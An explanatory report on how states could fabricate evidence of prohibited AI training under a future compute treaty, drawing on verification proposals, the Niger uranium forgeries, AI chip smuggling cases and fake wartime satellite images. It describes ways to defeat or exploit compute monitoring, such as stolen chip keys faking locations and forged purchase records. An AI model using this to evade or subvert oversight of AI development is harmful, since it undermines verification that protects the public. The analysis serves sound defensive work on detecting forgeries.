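# Fabricating evidence that a state is running prohibited AI training

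## What an accusation of prohibited AI training would rest on

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training is the process of setting them. The developer passes text, images or other data through the model, measures how far the output falls from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The whole process, from random weights to a usable model, is called a training run. The largest runs use thousands of AI chips for months. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that training consists of. A run's size is usually measured by its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on real numbers it used.

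Governments care about the size of a training run because it roughly indicates what the finished model can do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 and a US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in 2025, both used FLOP totals to identify models whose developers had extra duties to regulators, but neither capped the size of a run. Several groups of researchers who fear catastrophic harm from advanced AI want states to agree on a cap that nobody may exceed, or that nobody may exceed without permission. A prohibited training run is one that breaks such an agreement.

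Once an agreement exists, someone can frame an innocent state by making it look as though it has broken the agreement. No forgery of this kind has come to light, and no published study appears to take it as its main subject. The nearest literature is a handful of design studies on how states might check one another's compliance. These studies draw on expert interviews, earlier papers and reasoning about hardware, and nobody has yet operated the schemes they describe. They are therefore a fair guide to what kinds of evidence would exist, but a poor one to how often that evidence would mislead.

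### What the rules might forbid

A cap on FLOP is hard to police because outsiders can't observe the total directly. They have to infer it from how many chips ran, how hard and for how long. Designers of agreements therefore add rules about things an inspector can count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight proposals, starting from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control. In practice, monitored facilities must not do forbidden work, newly made chips must go only to monitored facilities, and existing chips outside the system must be found and brought into it.

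In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking AI chips over searching for covert data centers. Such data centers may be hard to detect, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. A developer can also spread one training run over many sites, and Scher and Thiergart worry that several sites with as few as 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

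Under rules like these, a state can be in breach without having trained anything, for example by failing to declare a hall of switched-off accelerators. This lowers what an accuser has to show. Proving that a training run passed a FLOP limit requires records of the computation, whereas alleging an undeclared data center requires a picture of a building and some reason to think it contains chips.

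Refusing inspectors could count as a breach too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that others could presume a state guilty if it would not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the agreement could make refusal itself an offence. An innocent state with military or commercial secrets at the site has honest reasons to refuse. So a forged item might only need to be convincing enough to trigger a demand for access, since the state's refusal could then be held against it.

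### The channels through which a breach would show

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks, one for the computing a state has declared and one for the computing it has not. For declared computing, a verifier has to confirm that the models came from the process the developer described and have the properties the rules require. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to account for how the known data centers' time is used and become confident that there are no hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts, and their paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

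Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips do and back those logs with hardware attestation, a statement signed with a secret key in the chip that identifies the chip and the software it runs. Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips. Analog sensors would record physical quantities such as power draw. The other three layers are protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the ordinary work of national intelligence agencies. The proposal treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to these layers.

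Scher and Thiergart describe a way to combine several of these, which they call compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of everything its chips have done. A verifier repeats part of the declared work (re-execution) in a facility that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and checks that the results agree. The data center then argues that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. An accuser in such a system would be claiming that more chip-hours are unexplained than the registry shows.

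The table lists the main channels of evidence and who would ordinarily hold the evidence from each. The last column shows how many of the eight proposals include each measure, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's classification.

| Channel | What an accuser could show | Who holds it | Proposals (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production tracking and location registry | Chips made, sold or moved without declaration | Chip makers, distributors, customs, the registry's keeper | 6 and 7 |
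| Satellite images | A building, its cooling equipment, its growth | Intelligence agencies, commercial operators | 6 |
| Power consumption monitoring | A load too large for the declared use | Utilities and grid operators, usually in the accused state | 5 |
| On-chip mechanisms | Telemetry (readings that chips report about themselves) and signed statements | The site's operator, with keys from the chip maker | 4 |
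| Off-chip taps and sensors | Traffic or power that does not fit the declared work | The verifier and the host together | 4 |
| Compute reports and re-execution | Gaps or mismatches in the record of work | The developer | 5 and 3 |
| Whistleblowers | Testimony, copied files | Individuals inside the accused state | 5 |
| Cyber and signals intelligence | Intercepted messages, stolen files | The accuser | 2 |
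| On-site and challenge inspections (the latter at short notice) | What inspectors find | The inspecting body, with the host's consent | 7 and 6 |

The counts measure how popular each kind of evidence is, which is little guide to its reliability. Six proposals include satellites, for instance, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellites dependable only for facilities above about 10 megawatts. Besides the evidence in the table, an accusation could rest on leaked weights, since a copy of a model that seems too capable to have come from any permitted training run could turn up anywhere.

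While many AI chips have no known owner, a state will struggle to refute an accusation that names no particular chips, because it would have to prove something about hardware that nobody has located. Drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten report that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, of which Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknowns. Somewhere between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that some of these chips could be in hidden facilities, but an accuser could also cite them to make a false claim about a hidden facility more plausible.

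Most of the technical layers also won't be ready soon. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the approaches they review need years of research and development. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the on-chip and off-chip layers until that work makes substantial progress, though they think whistleblower programs and interviews could give some assurance with little preparation. An accusation in the next few years would therefore rely much more on trade records, images, testimony and intelligence than on cryptographically signed data from chips.

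### Where diplomacy stands

As far as the public record to 3 December 2026 goes, no agreement in force between states limits the training of AI models.

The United States and China have held talks on AI, beginning with their first intergovernmental dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not outlast the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to restart the talks, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

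During Xi's state visit in late September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) carried the Chinese account, which matches the American one except that Washington prefers the term "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident, and quoted its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Analysts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* guessed that the channel might carry warnings about an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, neither of which is an oversized training run. One of them, Chris McGuire of the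 Council on Foreign Relations, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to an 11 November report from Russian state media, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,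 noted that neither side had explained how it would work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on their content, timing or application.

The White House also has a voluntary AI accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to dates for hiring external auditors and putting internal controls in place. The milestones CNA listed do not include a limit on training.

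No rule currently limits the size of a training run, and there is no public monitoring scheme. The worry is that states might reach a quick agreement, perhaps after an AI disaster, that takes effect before anyone has built a way to verify compliance. States could then accuse each other of a serious offence without shared records to settle the dispute.

### Four kinds of false evidence

Not all false evidence is invented, but an accuser might invent an item, such as an order for accelerators that nobody placed or an image of a data hall that does not exist. Invented evidence can be exposed because other records will not match it. The supplier would have no such order, and images of the site from other satellites would show a field.

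An accuser might instead alter genuine evidence, for example by inflating the figures in an electricity record or changing the date on a photograph. Much of the altered item will survive checking because much of it is true. But the utility or the photographer may still have the original, which could reveal the alteration.

Someone can misattribute evidence without altering it. They might caption a genuine image of a data center in one country as showing a site in another, or circulate an authentic log from a lawful run in state C as the log of a secret run in state B. Tests will correctly find no tampering. The misattribution shows up in the item's provenance, meaning its documented origin and who has held it since.

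Evidence can also be planted. Someone puts a genuine item in the place the accuser names, such as the weights of a prohibited model on a server in the accused state, or a pallet of unregistered accelerators in one of its warehouses. Inspectors acting in good faith could find the item themselves and report it accurately. The investigator has to ask how it got there and whether anyone at that site could have produced it. Producing a model's weights takes a long computation, so if the accused state had neither the chips nor the electricity for it, the weights came from elsewhere.

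Laboratory methods that work well on a doctored image may contribute almost nothing when a file has been planted, so investigators turn from examining the file to examining its surroundings.

### Authentic is not the same as true

Authentication establishes that an item's maker, date and place are what its presenter claims, and that nobody has changed it. It does not establish that the accusation is true, because a false accusation can rest on authentic evidence and a true one on forged evidence.

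State A might accuse state B of training a model above the limit and present as proof an invoice for 20,000 accelerators addressed to a company in B. Even if the invoice is genuine, B may be innocent, since the chips may not be installed yet, or may sit in a declared facility running a finished model for users, which involves no training. A forged invoice would not show that B is innocent either, because A's intelligence service may know about the run from a source it cannot expose and have forged the invoice to have something to show. B's experts would then demonstrate the forgery, and many onlookers would conclude that B did nothing.

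An exposed forgery counts somewhat in the accused state's favour, because an accuser with real proof would normally prefer to use it. That inference is weaker if the accuser may be withholding real proof to protect secret sources, or if a third party may have made the forgery and the accuser believed it. An investigating body should report separately on whether the evidence was forged and whether the state is running prohibited training, and it should keep investigating the second question after settling the first.

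### The verification problem turned round

The design studies mostly examine how a state could hide violations. Baker and colleagues want checks that work "even against states determined to conceal non-compliance", and Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to subvert the verification system, probably covertly. Both papers treat the inspected state as the likely liar, trying to understate its computation in the record, whereas someone framing a state is usually an outsider trying to overstate it.

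A state hiding a training run has to defeat every layer of checks, while someone framing a state can start trouble with a single alarming item. After that, however, each independent layer may provide evidence against the accusation. If power sensors, network taps and staff interviews all fit the declared work, one damning document is less convincing. The more redundancy the designers build in to catch cheats, the better an innocent state can clear itself, provided the layers were running before the accusation.

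Other parts of a verification scheme work against an innocent state. The designers sensibly tell inspectors to distrust records that the inspected state controls, but an innocent state would rely on its own logs, power readings and staff to clear itself. A scheme tuned to catch every cheat will also tend to have a higher false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags), which leaves more false alarms for someone to exploit. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake the chip's location. They have in mind a state concealing where its chips went, but a stolen key could also make an honest state's chip appear to be somewhere it has never been.

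Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any action when a verification tool is also a means of enforcement. They intend this to guard against abuse of the system, but it would also stop an accuser from acting alone on a single forged item.

### Who would gain, and what they hold

A rival that has signed the agreement and regrets it has the clearest motive to fabricate evidence. Baker and colleagues observe that one-sided restraint can put a state at a strategic disadvantage, which is why states want verification. A party that can show, or seem to show, that the other has already defected can resume training and blame its competitor. A state outside the agreement might benefit from a dispute between the two. Smaller players could also have motives, such as officials in either capital who opposed the agreement from the start, a company that wants a competitor's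 data center closed, or a faction inside the accused state that wants to ruin a ministry.

These parties have different materials. An outside government has images and intercepts, and Baker and colleagues describe this intelligence channel as harder for third parties to verify. An insider has logs, telemetry and perhaps the weights, and can put a false file among true ones on the accused state's own machines. A grid operator or customs office holds records kept for purposes unrelated to AI, which makes them valuable to an investigator. A forger would need help from someone there or a way into the system.

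Koopmanschap and Barten stress how few firms can make frontier accelerators. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced logic, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML builds the lithography machines. They see this concentration as an advantage because it makes the supply of new chips feasible to track. It also means that a few companies hold the most useful production records, and none of them are Chinese and several are in countries allied to the United States. If Washington accused Beijing on the strength of those records, Beijing could reasonably ask for more evidence than Washington's copy of them. Washington would have the same objection to power readings from a Chinese utility.

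## Forged purchase and shipping records for AI chips

Someone accusing a state of stockpiling AI chips will want records showing that the state bought them. Forged documents about uranium contributed to the case for invading Iraq in 2003, and official inquiries have since described how governments handled them. For chips, the evidence consists of trade statistics and smuggling cases. These sources can show how a particular deception worked, but not how often deceptions succeed.

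### The Niger papers

The papers were about a dozen letters on the letterhead of Niger's government, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Fake document tied to Niger Embassy*. They appeared to show Niger agreeing to supply Iraq with 500 tons of yellowcake, the lightly refined uranium ore that a weapons programme would need as raw material. Iraq was under UN sanctions, and the United States and Britain suspected it of restarting its nuclear programme.

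The US government learned what the documents said before it obtained them. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium* dates the first CIA report of a uranium deal to October 2001. A second report, in February 2002, gave the supposed "verbatim text" of the accord. Both reports came from the same foreign intelligence service, which the press widely believed was Italy's.

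The papers themselves arrived in October 2002, when Elisabetta Burba, a reporter for the Italian magazine Panorama, gave copies to the US embassy in Rome on her editor's orders. She also went to Niger to check the story and concluded that it was unreliable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Italians Debate Role in Operative's Saga*. The CIA concluded that Burba's documents were the basis of the February 2002 report, according to an official account published by the Justice Department. Her copies therefore did not independently confirm the earlier reports, though anyone who didn't compare the texts could have thought they did.

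A State Department analyst distrusted the Niger uranium papers as soon as he saw them. A validation stamp looked odd, and a companion paper described a joint military campaign against the world's major powers by Iraq and Iran, who were enemies. He later told investigators that this was "completely implausible", according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions* found that CIA analysts made no effort to get copies when they became available. Once copies arrived, neither the CIA nor the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency examined them closely enough to see the obvious problems. On 28 January 2003, President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa.

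The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had asked Washington for the evidence. Louis Charbonneau, who covered the inspections for Reuters, recalled in BusinessLIVE that the agency waited weeks for it. Jacques Baute, head of the IAEA's Iraq team, then established in a few hours, with some Google searches, that the documents were crude forgeries. The IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, explained the method to the Security Council on 7 March, in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. His staff asked Iraq and Niger about the allegation, and both denied it. The staff also obtained genuine correspondence from several bodies of Niger's government and compared its form, format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect letters. Outside experts agreed that the letters were not authentic.

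The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The embassy in Rome had by then held the papers for about five months. The invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke.

Many of the errors were basic. In *Fake Iraq documents 'embarrassing' for U.S.* (Ensor, 2003), sources called the signature of Niger's president on one letter "childlike". Another letter was dated October 2000, but it was on paper from a military government of the 1980s and had the signature of a foreign minister who had left office long before. One document gave the date of a meeting as "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday. The agreement also relied on an outdated legal provision.

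Ensor's sources said the minister had been out of office for 14 years. Others say only that it was more than a decade, and ElBaradei gave no figure. Either length of time would rule out a genuine signature. Ensor also reported that Secretary of State Colin Powell had cited the documents at the UN, but the Senate Intelligence Committee found that no draft of his speech included the Niger reporting.

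A more careful forger could have got the dates and ministers' names right and copied the letterhead and signatures from genuine letters, but making the sale itself believable would have been much harder. Cirincione (2004) pointed out in *Niger Uranium* that 500 tons was about a sixth of Niger's annual output. Both of the country's mines belonged to a French-led consortium that sold the ore to its own members before it was mined. Iraq already had more than 500 tons of natural uranium under IAEA seal. French intelligence also watched the trade closely. When the CIA asked in 2001 about a rumour that 200 tons had gone missing, a senior French official quickly confirmed that the supplies were secure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die*.

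Exposing the letters didn't end the argument over whether Iraq had wanted uranium. Tony Blair said that Britain's evidence came from separate intelligence. An official British inquiry later called the judgment "well-founded", though Cirincione notes that the same inquiry described the intelligence as inconclusive. ElBaradei had said only that "these specific allegations are unfounded", and he promised to follow up any further evidence.

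In the same speech he reported that Iraq had made genuine attempts to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes. The United States believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA reviewed design documents, procurement records, committee minutes and samples, interviewed the staff involved, and concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes to copy a rocket. The agency had needed only hours to expose the forged letters, but the tube orders took an extensive field investigation because the dispute was over what the tubes were for. Someone framing a state over AI chips might likewise do better with a real order and a false account of its purpose.

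### What a file on diverted chips would contain

Chip sales leave far more paperwork than the alleged uranium deal did. An accuser could present invoices, payment records and lists of serial numbers. They could also present an end-user certificate (the buyer's declaration of who will use the goods and for what), a bill of lading or air waybill (the carrier's receipt for the cargo), and a customs entry (the declaration made at a border). Someone other than the accuser should hold a matching record for each of these.

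| Item in the file | What it has to match | Who holds the matching record |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The seller's order book and delivery schedule | Chip maker, server assembler, distributor |
| End-user certificate | The copy lodged with the sale, and a user able to run the equipment | Seller's compliance office, the exporting state's licensing authority |
| Bill of lading or air waybill | A real voyage or flight, with the right weight and number of packages | Carrier, freight forwarder, port or airport, insurer |
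| Customs entry | The entry at the other end of the journey | Customs in the exporting, transit and importing countries |
| Serial numbers | Factory and warranty records, and on some chips an identity signed in hardware | Chip maker, server assembler, any international registry |
| Payment | A debit at one bank and a credit at another | Both banks, and any bank that passed the money on |

These pairings follow from how companies sell and ship goods. Nobody has tried them on a forged chip file.

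Payments are a good first check because the sums are so large. Two cases in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling to China, imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for one H100, an Nvidia data-center chip. An invoice for 20,000 of them should therefore come with payments of around $500 million. A forged transfer slip might look perfect, but the buyer's bank would have no record of the debit. A genuine transfer can still mislead, since it may have paid for something else.

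Serial numbers are even more useful, because a chip can only be in one place. If the numbers are invented, the chip maker will have no record of them. If they belong to real chips, an inspector can look for the chips at the location listed in the maker's and owner's records. Finding them there in lawful use would refute that part of the accusation.

Chip makers sometimes also have inspection records. Epoch AI reports that a broker who called himself William arranged an order for a Chinese appliance company so large, at $120 million, that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts William's 2,400 chips as smuggled, so a vendor's visit does not prove where the chips ended up.

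Investigators can cross-check a shipment between countries because both governments record it, but the two records can differ widely. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Ordinary differences in how countries classify goods and treat cargo in transit could also explain part of the gap. An inspector who found no Malaysian export entry for an alleged shipment would therefore learn little about whether the shipment took place.

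A third country's trade figures can help in checking whether purchase and shipping records are forged. Tom's Hardware reported Taiwanese statistics showing that exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached about $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent from a year earlier. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia that year to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Such records would be valuable in a later dispute, provided that Malaysia collected them before anyone made an accusation.

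The IAEA's work in Iraq is one model for collecting matching records. Its team of technical experts, customs investigators and computer forensic specialists went to the trading companies to learn how Iraq bought goods. Inspectors checking chip purchases would have to do the same in several countries, some of them friendly to the accuser.

### How far chips can be traced to an owner

An invented shipment would stand out against a complete list of AI chips and their owners, but no such list exists. The closest substitute is the Epoch AI estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, in which 4.5 million of 20.2 million chips (about 22 percent) are not traced to an owner.

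Koopmanschap and Barten give their totals in chips, but the figures look like H100-equivalents, a measure of computing capacity in which a newer chip counts for more than one H100 and an older one for less. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, which implies a total near 22 million. An investigator who compared these totals with an alleged shipment counted in physical chips could be badly wrong.

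Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip makers' sales and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, without following individual chips. This works well for the biggest buyers. Epoch AI assigns 71 percent of the capacity to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as of late 2025. But the method estimates who owns the chips, and a cloud company may rent its chips to anyone. Chip makers also book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler. The chips may not run in a data center until weeks or months later, so a chip missing from its expected building may still be on its way there.

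The chips' locations are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's survey of data centers, which was limited to large ones, identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the total. For most chips, then, public sources give at most a company name.

The estimate can expose only very large lies. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. An accusation that a state had hidden three million chips would exceed that ceiling. A forged order for 20,000 would be less than half a percent of the chips now untraced and would not contradict the estimate. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China also exclude smuggled chips, so nobody could use them to refute a claim that smugglers had delivered the hardware.

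An international registry could make forged purchase records easier to detect. The version that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient would track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility. Someone forging a purchase would then have to name chips that are registered elsewhere or not registered at all. For chips already sold, the registry would depend mainly on what states declared when they joined, so forged orders for older models would stay plausible for longer than those for new ones. Their paper doesn't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and without such a check either could dismiss an entry in the other's ledger.

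### What real diversion looks like on paper

US controls on chip exports to China have led to a growing number of documented cases of real diversion, in which chips are sent somewhere other than their declared destination. Evading the controls breaks American law rather than an AI agreement, but the people who do it use the same sellers, shippers and customs offices that a state hiding a prohibited training run would probably use.

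Epoch AI lists a dozen alleged or established cases of AI chip smuggling, ranging from a college student with six chips to a scheme involving about 80,000. Most of the allegations have not been through a court. In the largest case, US prosecutors indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through an intermediary that sent servers on to China. A smaller case, involving 1,776 H100s and a business called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal, and the chips are believed to have reached China. Another, involving 400 older A100 chips, is named after Janford Realtor, a business whose name suggests real estate. Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American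 Security.

The Supermicro indictment describes real sales to an intermediary, which prosecutors call Company-1, that was allegedly not the real user of the servers. According to the indictment, Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many servers. If that is right, any document presenting Company-1 as the user was false in substance, even though a laboratory would find nothing wrong with the paper, ink or signatures. A similar objection applied to the Niger deal, where the tonnage was implausible for that seller.

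Other diversions appear openly in trade data. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, searched export records and found six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, together worth $642,060. The shipments were bound for two Chinese companies through intermediary countries, including Vietnam. Researchers at C4ADS (2026) counted only chips explicitly mentioned in six months of government records, and they say their count almost certainly understates the true volume.

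The evidence is often incomplete even when prosecutors have had years to collect it. In the Supermicro case, the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, but Epoch AI believes, based on other passages, that at least half of the $2.5 billion in servers arrived there. Epoch AI also notes a long gap between the US Commerce Department's hold on shipments to Company-1 and the public indictment.

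Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 could have gone to China, but they could also have been in transit or in places that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that smugglers diverted none of them.

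### Telling a smuggler's false papers from a forger's

Missing export entries, front companies and false end users are normal in real smuggling, so they don't by themselves show that a file is forged. An accused state will naturally point to them as signs of forgery anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten genuine diversions involve a false end user and that nine in ten forged files do too. Finding a false end user would then leave the odds of forgery unchanged. But if the manufacturer has no record of the serial numbers in one genuine case in twenty and in half of the forged ones, that finding would multiply the odds of forgery by ten.

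Investigators can learn more from where a paper trail breaks than from whether it breaks. A smuggler has real chips and lies about where they are going, so the chip maker and the first seller's bank should have records of them, and the trail should become false or go cold somewhere near the real buyer. If someone has invented the purchase, the papers may lead neatly to the accused ministry, but the maker never built the chips and no bank moved the money. Investigators should therefore start with the factory and work forward, even though the accusation will draw attention to the final destination.

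Real smuggling also involves many people who exchange messages. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one such exchange. A purchase file with no messages, not even haggling or complaints about late deliveries, would be unusual, although a whistleblower might have copied only the formal papers.

An order for chips that don't exist might also be a swindle, with no intent to frame a state. Epoch AI cites newspaper investigations that found between 70 and 100 distributors in China offering restricted chips, though the reporters spoke to only some of them. A dishonest dealer could invoice a buyer for chips he never had, and a third party could later find the false invoice and believe it.

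This test is hardest to apply when the smuggled chips are real but are falsely tied to the state. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Reselling restricted chips is not illegal inside China, and many buyers are private firms. An accuser could take the genuine factory and payment records for a shipment to such a firm and add one forged letter linking the shipment to a secret state laboratory. Only the letter would be false, so the investigator would have to find out where the chips actually went.

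Several published estimates are not independent, though they may appear to corroborate one another. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built its figure for 2025 on CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI adapted part of CNAS's model. An accuser who cited all three would be counting some of the same evidence more than once, much as Washington did with the Niger letters.

### Forgeries that nobody has caught

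The Niger forgery is famous because it was poorly made. Most experts in Ensor's report ruled out the American, British and Israeli intelligence services as its makers because they thought those services would have produced something much more convincing. The Lawrence Journal-World's source suspected somebody at Niger's embassy in Rome who wanted quick money. The Italian newspaper La Repubblica instead blamed three people connected with Italian military intelligence, according to The American Prospect. The Senate Intelligence Committee did not look into who forged the documents because the FBI was investigating.

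The experts' reasoning assumes that better forgeries are possible. If a competent intelligence service has made some, governments may still be treating them as genuine evidence. Other suspect documents are never established as real or forged, such as those on Iran's alleged weapons work, which Tehran calls fake.

Researchers who study smuggling have the same problem and at least try to correct for it. Epoch AI guesses that outsiders have detected about a quarter of diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This rough guess is one reason the estimate of smuggled chips has such a wide range. Nobody has even a rough detection rate for forged evidence in disputes between states.

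The few hours that Baute needed are a poor guide to how long the next case would take. The forgeries he examined were careless, and Niger's government had supplied genuine letters for comparison. An inspector checking well-forged chip records would have to wait for answers from manufacturers, banks and customs offices in half a dozen countries, and some of them might refuse.

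## Fake and altered images of data centers

An accuser who can't prove that a state bought AI chips could instead publish a fake or altered image of the building where the chips are supposedly running. No such case is known, so the nearest evidence comes from fact-checks of fake satellite images in wartime and laboratory experiments on software for detecting them. The fact-checks explain well how the fakes were exposed, but most of those fakes only had to fool social media users. An inspectorate would be harder to fool, and a forger trying to deceive one would take more care.

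### The Tehran Times image

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, the Tehran Times, a state-linked English-language newspaper, posted two satellite images on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post drew more than 950,000 views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). Copies in several languages brought the total into the millions, according to an AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

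Both images actually showed a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. DW matched the "before" image to a Google Earth capture dated 10 February 2025. The "after" image, supposedly taken a year later following an air strike, had the same row of cars parked in the same places, so someone had almost certainly added the damage to the old photograph.

The added damage was poorly done, with buildings that changed shape between the two images and debris that formed repeating patterns. In *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, a fact-check for the Australian news agency AAP, Summers (2026) examined what appears to be the same pair of images and noticed extra buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" image. Summers also ran that image through Google's detector for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI tools put into the images they make. The detector found the watermark, which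 meant Google's AI had generated "all or part" of the image.

But Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain. Genuine images from the satellite operators Planet Labs and Airbus showed damage there, including to the white dome visible in the Tehran Times pair, though the details differed from the fake. Al Jazeera also reported that two ballistic missiles had hit Al Udeid, a US base in Qatar. The picture was fake and its stated location was wrong, but Iran had damaged the base it showed. A forged image of a data center could likewise accompany a true accusation.

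### Delayed satellite images

Fact-checkers exposed the Bahrain fake by 3 March partly because they had genuine images for comparison. Planet's high-resolution images are usually available a few hours after a satellite takes them, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026). In March the company imposed a 96-hour delay on images of the Middle East, and about a week later extended it to two weeks. It said the delay was meant to keep adversaries from using the images to attack allied personnel and civilians.

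Vantor, the other large American operator, blocked images of US and allied bases. Both companies told the Washington Post that they were not acting on government orders, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Planet later withheld images of Iran and the Gulf states, this time citing a request from the US government, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. The restriction covered images going back to 9 March.

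Journalists lost a way to check both sides. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, noted that reporters had used such images to conclude that an American missile had probably hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing about 175 people. Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem". He was not sure that an indefinite hold did, and guessed that embarrassment was the reason for it.

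A two-week delay in releasing satellite images would do less harm in a dispute over a data center than in one over a missile strike, because a building stays where it is, while smoke clears within hours. An indefinite hold is more worrying because the United States could accuse another state of hiding a data center, then ask American operators to withhold images that would refute the accusation. The accused state would then depend on Airbus, its own satellites, or public ones such as the European Union's Sentinel-2. An agreement could reduce this risk by requiring operators to keep supplying images to the inspectorate during a dispute.

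### What an overhead image shows

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a large AI data center from a warehouse or factory when seen from above. The chips produce so much heat that cooling units usually stand around the building or on its roof. Backup generators sit in rows along its sides. A substation connects the site to the grid, though in China a plain rectangular building often covers it.

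Successive images also show how a site developed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a data center in Inner Mongolia from the clearing of the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and colored smears over some of the cooling fans indicated that they were turning. Moving fans leave these smears because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above the first building's cooling towers, while a crane still stood over another building. In May, that building's fans were turning too, and cars were parked outside.

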